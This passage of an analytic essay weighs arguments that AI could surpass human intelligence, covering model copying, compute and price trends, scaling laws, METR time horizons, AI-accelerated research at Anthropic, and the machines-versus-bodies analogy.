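He cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, in long-term memory. A neural network with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes, which is 16,000 times as much. This comparison overstates the machine's advantage, because the estimate for people measures what they have learned, whereas a network's weights take up the same space however little it has learned.

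Bostrom also counts reliability as an advantage. Transistors make fewer errors than neurons, and they don't get tired after a few hours or start to decay after a few decades. But a large computer has so many parts that some fail often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a language model on 16,384 chips. Unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. The engineers lost little time because they regularly saved the model's weights and restarted from the latest copy, which nobody can do with an injured brain.

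Programs are also easier to change than brains. In Sotala's example, computers solved a standard production-planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. Once somebody finds a better algorithm, every machine that runs the program can use it the next day.

Bostrom also imagines adding whole new abilities. Seeing takes far more computation than geometry, but people find it much easier because the brain has dedicated machinery for it. A digital mind might have similar machinery for engineering or programming.

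People wrote the planning program and understood how it worked. A trained neural network is much harder to improve by hand. Anyone can change its weights, but nobody can look through a trillion of them and pick the ones to change to make it a better chemist. Sotala admits that most of the advantages on his list depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. His fallback is to make thousands of copies of a mind, change each one differently, test them all and delete those that got worse. AI developers do something similar when they train many variants of a model and keep the best. This method works without much understanding of the model, but every trial uses compute.

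### What copies can share

Raising an American child to age 18 cost between $216,000 and $252,000 around 2010, according to figures Sotala cites. Copying 2 terabytes of model weights over a 400-gigabit-per-second link takes 40 seconds.

Each copy of a model still needs chips, so the supply of hardware limits how many copies can run, much as food limits human populations. But one set of weights loaded onto a group of chips can serve many users at once, which loosens the limit.

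Copies of a network can also share what they learn. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate in physics, explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that thousands of identical networks can each train on different data and then average their weight changes.

Copies of a model can learn from each other's data by averaging their weight changes. For example, two copies of the simple unit described earlier start with weights of 0.8 and −0.1. The first copy's examples would change these weights by +0.04 and 0, and the second's by +0.02 and −0.06. Both copies instead apply the average changes, +0.03 and −0.03, and end up with weights of 0.83 and −0.13. If both processed the same number of examples, basic training would have produced exactly this step in a single copy that processed all of them.

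The method depends on the copies starting out identical, or nearly so. Two networks trained separately can learn the same skill but store it differently. Suppose one network's first unit detects vertical lines and its second detects horizontal ones, while the other network has them reversed. Averaging their weights would produce two units that each respond to a muddle of both. People have the same problem because no two brains have matching connections, so they have to teach each other through words and demonstrations.

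In the abstract of a 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, Hinton says copies of a network share information millions of times more efficiently than people do. Counting bits would give an even larger multiple, since a 400-gigabit-per-second link carries about 10 billion times the 39 bits per second that Coupé and colleagues measured in speech. But much of what the copies exchange is redundant, and nobody has a good way to measure how much knowledge a set of weight changes contains. The exact multiple is therefore a guess, though it's hard to see how the gap could be small.

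According to Hinton, two machines can run the same weights only if they carry out the same calculation in the same way. Each transistor therefore has to settle on a definite 0 or 1 despite small flaws and electrical noise, which takes precise manufacturing and a lot of energy.

An alternative is analog hardware, which computes with continuously varying quantities such as voltages. It could use very little power by exploiting the quirks of each device. But the connection strengths it learned would suit only that device, and the knowledge would be lost when the device failed. A new device would have to learn by imitating the old one's outputs, which Hinton calls slow and painful, like education. He thinks brains work this way. If he is right, people's low energy use and their inability to copy what they know have the same cause.

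Copies of today's AI systems normally pool weight changes only during training, and mostly run with fixed weights once deployed. Copies working on the same project share what they find by writing text for one another, as human colleagues do, though they read and write much faster. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases instead, so that each knew what any of them had learned in the past hour.

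### Thousands of copies at work

In 2012 Sotala estimated that a digital mind could run 12,000 copies of itself if it took over as many home computers as the most successful malware of the time had. He assumed that home computers would become a hundred times more powerful and that the mind would need 10^13 FLOP/s.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now runs more than twice that number of AI agents on hardware it has the right to use. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000. Both articles rely on Anthropic's own count.

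These agents aren't equivalent to 30,000 researchers, or to the complete minds Sotala meant. Anthropic rates Claude as leading 26 percent of its AI research and development, which means Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The company doesn't consider Claude fully autonomous in any area it measured. The count is good evidence that copying works on a large scale, but not of how much the copies accomplish.

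Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. In 2026, its co-founder Jarred Sumner, who now works at Anthropic, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Anthropic reports that this produced a million lines of code in less than two weeks, and that projects of this kind used to take years. Anthropic sells the tool Sumner used, but programmers outside the company have also examined the project.

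According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner found the rewrite was going too slowly, so he divided it among four separate working directories and ran 16 copies of Claude in each. These 64 copies rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. Every change went through two reviews designed to find faults. None of the resulting code compiled at first, meaning it couldn't yet be turned into a working program, so Claude spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors.

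By his own account, quoted in Willison (2026), Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the process, reading outputs by hand for bugs and having Claude change the procedure when he found them.

Brooks's warning about adding people to a late project applies less to copies, because a 64th copy doesn't need to be taught Rust. But translating a program is also unusually easy to divide up, because the old code determines what each piece of new code has to do. Bun also had about a million automatic checks that worked regardless of the language the program was written in, so the copies could find many of their mistakes without asking anyone. A team designing a new product has no old code to follow and no such checks already written.

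### The same mistakes, many times over

Sixty-four copies of a model have less to offer one another than 64 colleagues do, because they tend to have the same blind spots.

If five reviewers each miss one bug in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of them will miss the same bug less than 1 percent of the time. But if they all miss the same bugs, five reviewers are no better than one. Shared errors also limit how much averaging improves estimates, such as how long a project will take. The average estimate of n judges whose errors have a correlation of r is as accurate as the average from n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, the average estimate of 30,000 copies is only about as accurate as that of two independent judges.

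Language models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both got the answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Many of these models came from different companies, and copies of a single model presumably agree even more often. Developers can introduce some variety by giving the copies different instructions or adding randomness to their choices. They can also use checks that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as a compiler, which can reject faulty code even if every copy approved it.

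Copies also have to coordinate. Sotala suggests that copies designed without self-interest could cooperate perfectly, since they would all have the same goals. John Danaher, in an article for IEET, a technology think tank, doubts that it is that simple. He thinks some self-interest might be useful to any highly intelligent machine, and notes that even ants in a colony don't cooperate perfectly.

Shared goals wouldn't remove the problem of coordination. Two copies with the same aim can still edit the same file at the same time, or each assume that the other has run the tests. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of agent team, giving them the same tools and limiting how much text they could process. On a financial analysis task that divided easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 81 percent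 better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse. Better models may coordinate better, but part of the loss comes from the structure of the task, as we would expect from Amdahl's law.

Supervision takes effort too, and Anthropic can add agents much faster than it can add people to watch them. An automatic monitor checks each agent's actions before they take effect, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious cases.

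### Twenty-five-fold against 4 percent

Because people can copy AI systems, more hardware can mean more workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the compute available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that running a model of a given ability becomes about 10 times more efficient each year. Multiplying these figures gives 25-fold annual growth in the number of AI workers, compared with about 4 percent for human researchers.

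The hardware figure has held up well. MacAskill and Moorhouse based it mainly on the combined FLOP/s of Nvidia's chips, which had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and raised it slightly to allow for chips left out of that count. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (2026) covers more chip designers and finds growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

The factor of 10 is less secure. MacAskill and Moorhouse derived it from prices. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens (words and word fragments) processed by its GPT-3.5 model. By early 2025 a model that scored better on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04 per million tokens. The price fell 500-fold in under three years, but that figure comes from one pair of models and one test.

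Other price studies give a wide range of results. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2025) found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models.

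These results make 10-fold a year a reasonable estimate for the fall in prices, but that figure shouldn't be multiplied by growth in hardware. Prices fall partly because chips get cheaper, which the hardware figure already reflects, and partly because companies undercut one another. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects and found that better algorithms lowered prices by only about 3-fold a year.

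MacAskill and Moorhouse's footnotes support a figure close to that. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of a network multiplied by the amount of data it learns from, and developers usually increase the two together. Suppose a better algorithm allows a network one-third the size to reach the same level with one-third of the data. Training then takes one-ninth as much compute, and running the network takes one-third as much. By this reasoning, the tenfold yearly gain they report for training would reduce the compute needed to run a model by a factor of the square root of 10, or about 3.2.

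Replacing 10 with 3 makes a large difference within a few years:

| | Growth per year | Time to double | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 4 percent | about 18 years | 1.2 times as many |
| AI workers, with costs falling 3-fold | 7.5-fold | about 4 months | about 24,000 times as many |
| AI workers, with costs falling 10-fold | 25-fold | about 2.6 months | about 10 million times as many |

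Even the lower estimate for AI is far above the human growth rate, so AI's rate is higher whichever price study is right.

However, the comparison matters only once AI can do the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply their growth rate to the period after AI systems can together do almost all of the thinking that research requires. Until then, extra copies can only do more of the parts that AI can already do. If AI can do half the work on a project, even unlimited copies can at most double the speed, because people still have to do the other half. The calculation also holds each copy's ability fixed, so it leaves out any gains in ability from more compute.

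Adding more workers also doesn't speed up progress proportionally. As with human research, discoveries get harder to make as a field advances, and researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a model in which research effort has to grow at least 600-fold over a decade to produce a century's progress in that time.

### Power, chips, data, money and delay

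Computers are still far below the limits set by physics. Sotala cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could perform up to 10^40 operations a second, compared with roughly 10^15 for a modern AI chip. Practical limits will slow growth long before computers approach that speed.

Electricity may be the nearest limit. By 2025, the compute used in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought that year that it could grow another 10,000-fold, to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, before running into power and other limits. At that rate, this would take just over six years.

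In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts. That is enough to power about 47 million brains at 20 watts each. This comparison covers only energy use, and nobody has established how much human thinking a watt of computing can replace. It therefore doesn't show that the data centre thinks as much as 47 million people, or that a machine needs 47 million times as much power as a brain to match one person.

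A data centre also does many jobs at once. If eight chips together use 10 kilowatts to run 100 agents, each agent uses 100 watts, about as much as a resting human body.

Energy use during learning gives a very different ratio. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years, and Colossus 2 at full capacity uses that much in about 13 seconds. Training a large model takes far more energy than educating a person, but a company has to train the model only once, however many copies it runs.

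Power supply is still a serious constraint. If the largest data centre site doubled its capacity every year, it would need about 30 gigawatts in five years, roughly Britain's average electricity use. New power stations and transmission lines often take longer to build than the data centres they supply.

Chip production is also slow to expand. A new factory takes several years to build. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines.

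Data is a different sort of limit, because buying more chips doesn't produce more human writing. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated the supply of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens in *Will we run out of data?*, and expected developers to use all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, and on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

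Money may run short before any of these does. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much compute each year. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, its cost grows about 3.3-fold. At that rate, a company that spends $100 million on a training run this year would spend about $41 billion on one in five years. Investors will fund that only as long as they expect to earn the money back from the models.

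Delay is the hardest limit to overcome by spending more money. Training proceeds in steps, and each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced. Thousands of chips can divide up the examples within a step, but they can't begin the next one early. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel through 4,000 kilometres of optical fibre, so two sites that far apart sharing a training run can exchange weight changes at most 50 times a second, even with unlimited bandwidth. Developers can use fewer steps with more examples in each, but beyond a certain size, adding examples brings little benefit.

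Other delays come from outside the computer. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports two examples from Anthropic: faster AI can't reveal the effects of taking a drug for decades, and it can't bring forward an election whose date the constitution fixes. Anthropic has a smaller delay in its own programming, where the slowest step is now people reviewing code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

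Estimates differ on how much these delays hold back AI research. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require a rise in its staff's productivity about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a speed-up of about 40-fold in staff work, and argues that about 5-fold would be enough.

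Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of their disagreement. A 40-fold speed-up in staff work doubles a project's overall pace if that work takes up about 51 percent of the project's time. With a 5-fold speed-up, the share has to be about 63 percent. Neither side has measured that share, and researchers with faster assistants would probably reorganise their work, which the law doesn't account for. Researchers spend much of the remaining time waiting for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips, and every additional copy of the model needs chips too.

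## Does more computing power make a machine more able?

Premise 3 is that more compute makes a machine more able, and that the gains continue past the level of the best people. Language models provide the clearest test of the first claim, because developers can train many versions that differ only in size, data or compute and measure how well each predicts text.

A language model learns by guessing the next token. It assigns a probability to every possible token. To measure its error, researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, average this over many tokens and reverse the sign. They call the result the loss. A loss of 6 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 400, while a loss of 3 means about 1 in 20.

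### A formula for error

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks with 768 to 1.5 billion weights. Error fell smoothly as they added weights, data or compute, and the trend for compute held over a hundred-million-fold range. The network's shape mattered much less. A network with 6 layers came within 3 percent of the error of one with 48.

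A scaling law is a fitted formula that describes such a trend. Its general form is:

error = floor + a × compute^(−b)

The floor is the error that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure which word follows "My favourite colour is". The error above the floor is reducible, and b sets how fast it falls as compute grows.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted their law without a floor, treating all the error as reducible, and found an exponent b of about 0.05. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. Halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the error could not keep falling to zero.

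Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included a floor and separated the effects of size and data:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the floor, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. If N grows while D stays the same, the last term doesn't shrink, so a bigger network soon stops helping. The fit to more than 400 models gave E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. When a developer divides compute between size and data in the best way, these values make b about 0.15 for the reducible error. Ten times the compute then removes about 30 percent of that error, and halving the error takes about 90 times the compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, rebuilt part of the data and fitted the formula again. With its values, halving the error takes about 50 times the compute.

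The figure of a million is for halving the total error, while the figure of 90 is for halving only the part above the floor. For a model with an error of 2.69, which is 1 above the floor, the formula with a floor predicts that 90 times the compute would reduce the total to 2.19, a fall of 19 percent. Kaplan's formula predicts a fall of 20 percent for the same increase. The two formulas give nearly the same result for this model, but they differ on how much of the remaining error could ever be removed.

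Kaplan and colleagues disagree more with Hoffmann and colleagues about how to use the compute. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight per token, so extra compute can go toward a larger network, more data or both. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the network 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both about 3.2-fold. Hoffmann's group traced the difference partly to Kaplan's use of one training schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to.

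DeepMind's researchers tested their answer by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many weights but learned from only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests and needed less compute to run. For two years developers had been using much of their compute inefficiently, so the amount of compute alone doesn't determine how good a model is.

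The formulas also become less reliable outside the range that researchers used to fit them. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula fits its own data well but predicts the error of large models from small ones less accurately as the gap in compute between them grows.

### Are the returns poor?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that people have misread these results, which he takes as evidence of poor but predictable scaling. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he defines accuracy as one divided by the error, so halving the error doubles the accuracy. With a b of 0.05, the compute needed then grows as the 20th power of the accuracy. Computer scientists usually count a problem as tractable if the computation it needs grows as a fixed power of its size, but in practice that power is rarely above 3. Ord says they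 would rarely count a problem as tractable if the power were 20. This steep growth is hard to see on graphs of scaling laws because both axes are logarithmic and the line runs from corner to corner whatever its slope.

He thinks better algorithms don't change this. They cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, but the next improvement still requires multiplying compute by the same factor as before.

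Ord is right about the cost, but his measure of accuracy makes the benefit look small. When the error falls from 6 to 3, his measure only doubles, while the probability of the right token rises twentyfold. He also takes the bend in the Chinchilla curve as a sign of still worse returns. But we would expect some of that bend as a model approaches the floor, where the remaining error comes mostly from unpredictability in the text rather than a defect in the model.

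Progress per FLOP also differs from progress per year. Ord cites estimates that compute grew 4-fold a year while algorithms became 3 times more efficient each year, which together act like 12-fold annual growth in compute. At that rate, a million-fold increase takes less than six years. Ord accepts that progress over time has been impressive, but his complaint is about how much compute it took.

Small falls in error have also brought large gains in usefulness. By Ord's figures, OpenAI used about 5,000 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-2. Under Kaplan's formula, this increase alone would cut the error by only 35 percent. But GPT-2 wrote grammatical text with little meaning, while GPT-4 answered sophisticated questions about law and science.

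Part of the explanation is that the error is an average over many tokens. Most tokens are easy, such as the second half of a common word, and even a weak model gets them right. The remaining error comes largely from hard tokens, such as the answer to a sum or the name of the murderer at the end of a detective story. A model that gets more of these right has learned something useful, even if its average error hardly changes.

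Small improvements in accuracy also matter more in long jobs. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A worker who fails at 1 percent of steps finishes the job 37 percent of the time, and one who fails at 0.1 percent finishes it 90 percent of the time.

Researchers can't infer the returns to computing power from the error curve, so they have to measure what the models can do. This doesn't mean the returns are good in general.

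### Three ways to improve a model

Developers have improved models by training them with more compute, finding better algorithms, and letting them use more compute while they answer.

Models use more compute to answer a question when they write out a long chain of reasoning first, or make many attempts and pick the best. Running a network takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token, so a model of Chinchilla's size uses about 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP to write 100 tokens, and a thousand times as much to write 100,000. Training Chinchilla took about 40 million times as much compute as writing one of the longer answers.

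Returns also diminish when a model uses more compute per answer. OpenAI's chart of its o1 model's scores on a mathematics competition shows accuracy rising in a straight line as compute per answer grows on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute by the same factor. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord compares this with brute force, in which researchers run a model hundreds or thousands of times on a problem and keep the best solution. Brute force produces curves of a similar shape, so the chart alone can't show that o1 was doing anything cleverer.

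*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* suggests that more computing power might still be worth paying for despite poor average returns, for example if a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query couldn't. This works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. If a model solves a problem in 5 percent of attempts, 20 independent attempts have a 64 percent chance of including a solution, but a person or program still has to recognise it.

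How much each of the three has contributed is uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the yearly gains at 4.5-fold from training compute, 3-fold from algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after the main training. The last figure comes from an informal estimate by Anthropic. These later improvements include better prompts, tools and ways of choosing among answers, and much of this category consists of using extra compute well while answering. Because the three gains multiply, their shares are calculated from their logarithms. By these estimates, training compute accounts for about 41 percent of the total and the other two for about 30 percent each.

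Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect more recent estimates of algorithmic progress. For the main training alone, the estimates range from 2.5-fold to 3-fold a year at the largest scale. For the whole process, one estimate is 3.5-fold a year and another is 10-fold, which roughly matches MacAskill and Moorhouse's 3 times 3. Training compute would account for 55 percent of the gains under the 3.5-fold estimate and about 40 percent under the 10-fold estimate.

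The estimates vary partly because nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers estimate how much of the improvement comes from extra compute and attribute the rest to algorithms. But the rest includes gains from better training data, and one researcher they cite thinks those gains make up most of it. Companies have also published little about how much compute they have used since 2024.

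The division of credit between algorithms and compute may be partly artificial. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved only 1.5-fold a year for small models, much more slowly than for the largest. If some new methods help only in very large networks, they are of little use without the compute, and the resulting gains can't be divided between the two.

### How long a task?

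METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, where length is the time a skilled person takes. The model itself is usually several times faster. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks and times them. It then runs the model on each task several times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

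*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The doubling time has since shortened. A dashboard by Dror Poleg, based on METR's results file, puts it at 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's revised set of tasks, gives about 3.5 months for the most recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

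A model with a two-hour horizon can still fail at some two-hour tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Employers usually need work that succeeds more than half the time. Ord proposes a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person. An agent that completes 50 percent of one-hour tasks would then complete 25 percent of two-hour tasks. It would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of under a minute. In this model, halving the failure rate per minute doubles the agent's horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given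 success rate, at every success rate. This fits METR's finding that the 50 and 80 percent horizons show very similar trends.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Measuring a model's horizon requires tasks near the limit of its ability. When a model solves nearly every task in the set, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 percent depends on a handful of the longest tasks, or is longer than any of them. Changing the result on one or two tasks could then move the estimate by many hours. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would likewise take many more tasks than METR has.

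Equal steps on the scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in horizons must have come from models passing through this easier range, but that doesn't explain the growth beyond 30 minutes, where difficulty rises steadily again.

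The larger doubt is about the tasks, most of which are in programming, machine learning or computer security, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR says that its times match what a new employee or a freelancer would need, and that someone who already knew the project would often be faster. The models it tested also do worse on messier tasks, and considerably worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

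In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI to argue that horizons are much shorter for real work than METR's chart suggests. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on the chart had implied. Companies choose what they release and how they define success, so his comparison doesn't settle how fast ability is growing. But it is evidence against using METR's horizon to predict when AI could take over a whole job.

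METR has tried to close this gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published in November, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on problems whose answers a program can check, and it is much harder to train them this way to choose a good research question.

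### One number for many tests

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so two models can be placed on the same scale even if they took different tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the rise in the best score at about 15 points a year since April 2024. A later update by the group, with data to September 2026, puts it at 14.

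A point does not translate directly into work, but Cunningham and colleagues give some comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

They also find that scores on the index rise by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.72 (the base of natural logarithms), or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, the index should rise by about 17 points a year. The measured rate is only slightly lower, which is decent evidence for the first half of premise 3. The same relationship also supports Ord, since each further 15 points takes ten times as much compute as the last 15 did.

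The index has the same weaknesses as the tests it is built from. Most of these tests have answers that are easy to check, and developers pay attention to the tests when they train new models. A model could gain 15 points without getting any better at managing a project or noticing that a client has asked for the wrong thing.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If models help researchers find better algorithms, the gains from compute could speed up further gains, as Good expected. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold speed-up of its own research, but in November METR published a review of Anthropic's internal data that came closer to finding one.

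According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's reviewers, who worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On the index of benchmarks that Anthropic uses, improvement was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of it to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain.

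The earlier estimates were not far off. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post on the review, that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier. METR's figure is higher partly because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump with Mythos.

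There are good reasons for caution. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the review, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these estimates very little weight, and rightly, since the company's progress had at most tripled.

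AI progress can speed up without continuing to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues ask when it would accelerate without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They assume that each 1 percent improvement in algorithms makes the next one harder, so keeping up the pace takes 1 percent more research effort. That improvement also adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch index, so each full point must raise research effort by about 15 percent to maintain the pace.

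To estimate the actual figure, they start from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with Claude. If AI gave no benefit at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a rise of 16 points on the index brought that fourfold gain, or about 9 percent a point. That is below the 15 percent mark, and they think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. On these numbers, AI makes research faster, but progress would slow again if companies stopped adding people and chips.

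However, 9 percent is an average since early 2025, and the authors believe that the return on each point is rising. METR's later finding is consistent with this. In a research note published by METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration very loose and say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is most useful for identifying what to measure. Its most important quantity, the extra research that a slightly better model makes possible, has the least data behind it.

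The feedback could weaken because AI may improve only some parts of the process, which limits the overall gain, as in Amdahl's law. Some parts also have little room to improve. Software that uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce spurts of growth, in which AI quickly exhausts one kind of improvement and progress then depends on another.

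Experiments are another constraint. By one estimate, 90 percent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and other trial runs rather than the final training of its products. More thinking can help researchers choose better experiments, but they still have to run them. Economists have tried to work out how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but the results so far are inconclusive. METR saw no major obstacle at Anthropic that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it said it had little confidence in this conclusion.

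The cost of experiments would matter most if the best new methods worked only at large scale. Researchers couldn't then find them through small, cheap trials and would need something close to a full training run for each serious candidate. A thousand copies of a model could then propose ideas much faster than any company could test them.

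## What does the record of machines outdoing bodies show?

The scaling laws for language models have no special point at the level of the best people, so they can't show on their own that the gains continue past it. The history of machines and bodies is indirect evidence on that question. People who appeal to it reason roughly like this:

1. Evolution produced muscles, legs and wings, and engineers later outdid each of them at its main job with a different design.
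2. The brain is another product of evolution, and it developed under similar constraints.
3. So engineers may outdo the brain at thinking, again with a different design.

This is an argument by analogy, so its conclusion could be false even if both premises are true. A single crane is enough to refute the view that nothing people build can beat an evolved organ at its own job. But such cases can't prove that a machine can out-think people. They can only make it more likely, and how much more depends on whether the reasons machines outdo muscles also apply to brains.

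Some of those reasons do apply. An animal has to grow from a single cell and stay alive at every stage, and evolution can only modify what the parents already had. No animal rolls on wheels, probably because blood vessels and nerves can't cross a freely turning axle, and no flesh could survive the heat inside a petrol engine. Brains have similar limits, including slow nerve fibres and the space their wiring takes up. Engineers working in metal and silicon escape both sets of limits.

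This shared cause is the main reason the analogy is persuasive, but it applies only to speed and size. An engine with twice the power can pull roughly twice the load, while doubling a computer's compute helps only if the program can use it.

### The albatross and the jumbo jet

Most versions of the analogy rest on a few famous examples. One is flight, and AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared the energy efficiency of two animals and nine machines. It measured the distance each flyer covers per unit of energy, and also that distance multiplied by the flyer's mass, to account for the greater weight that heavy flyers move.

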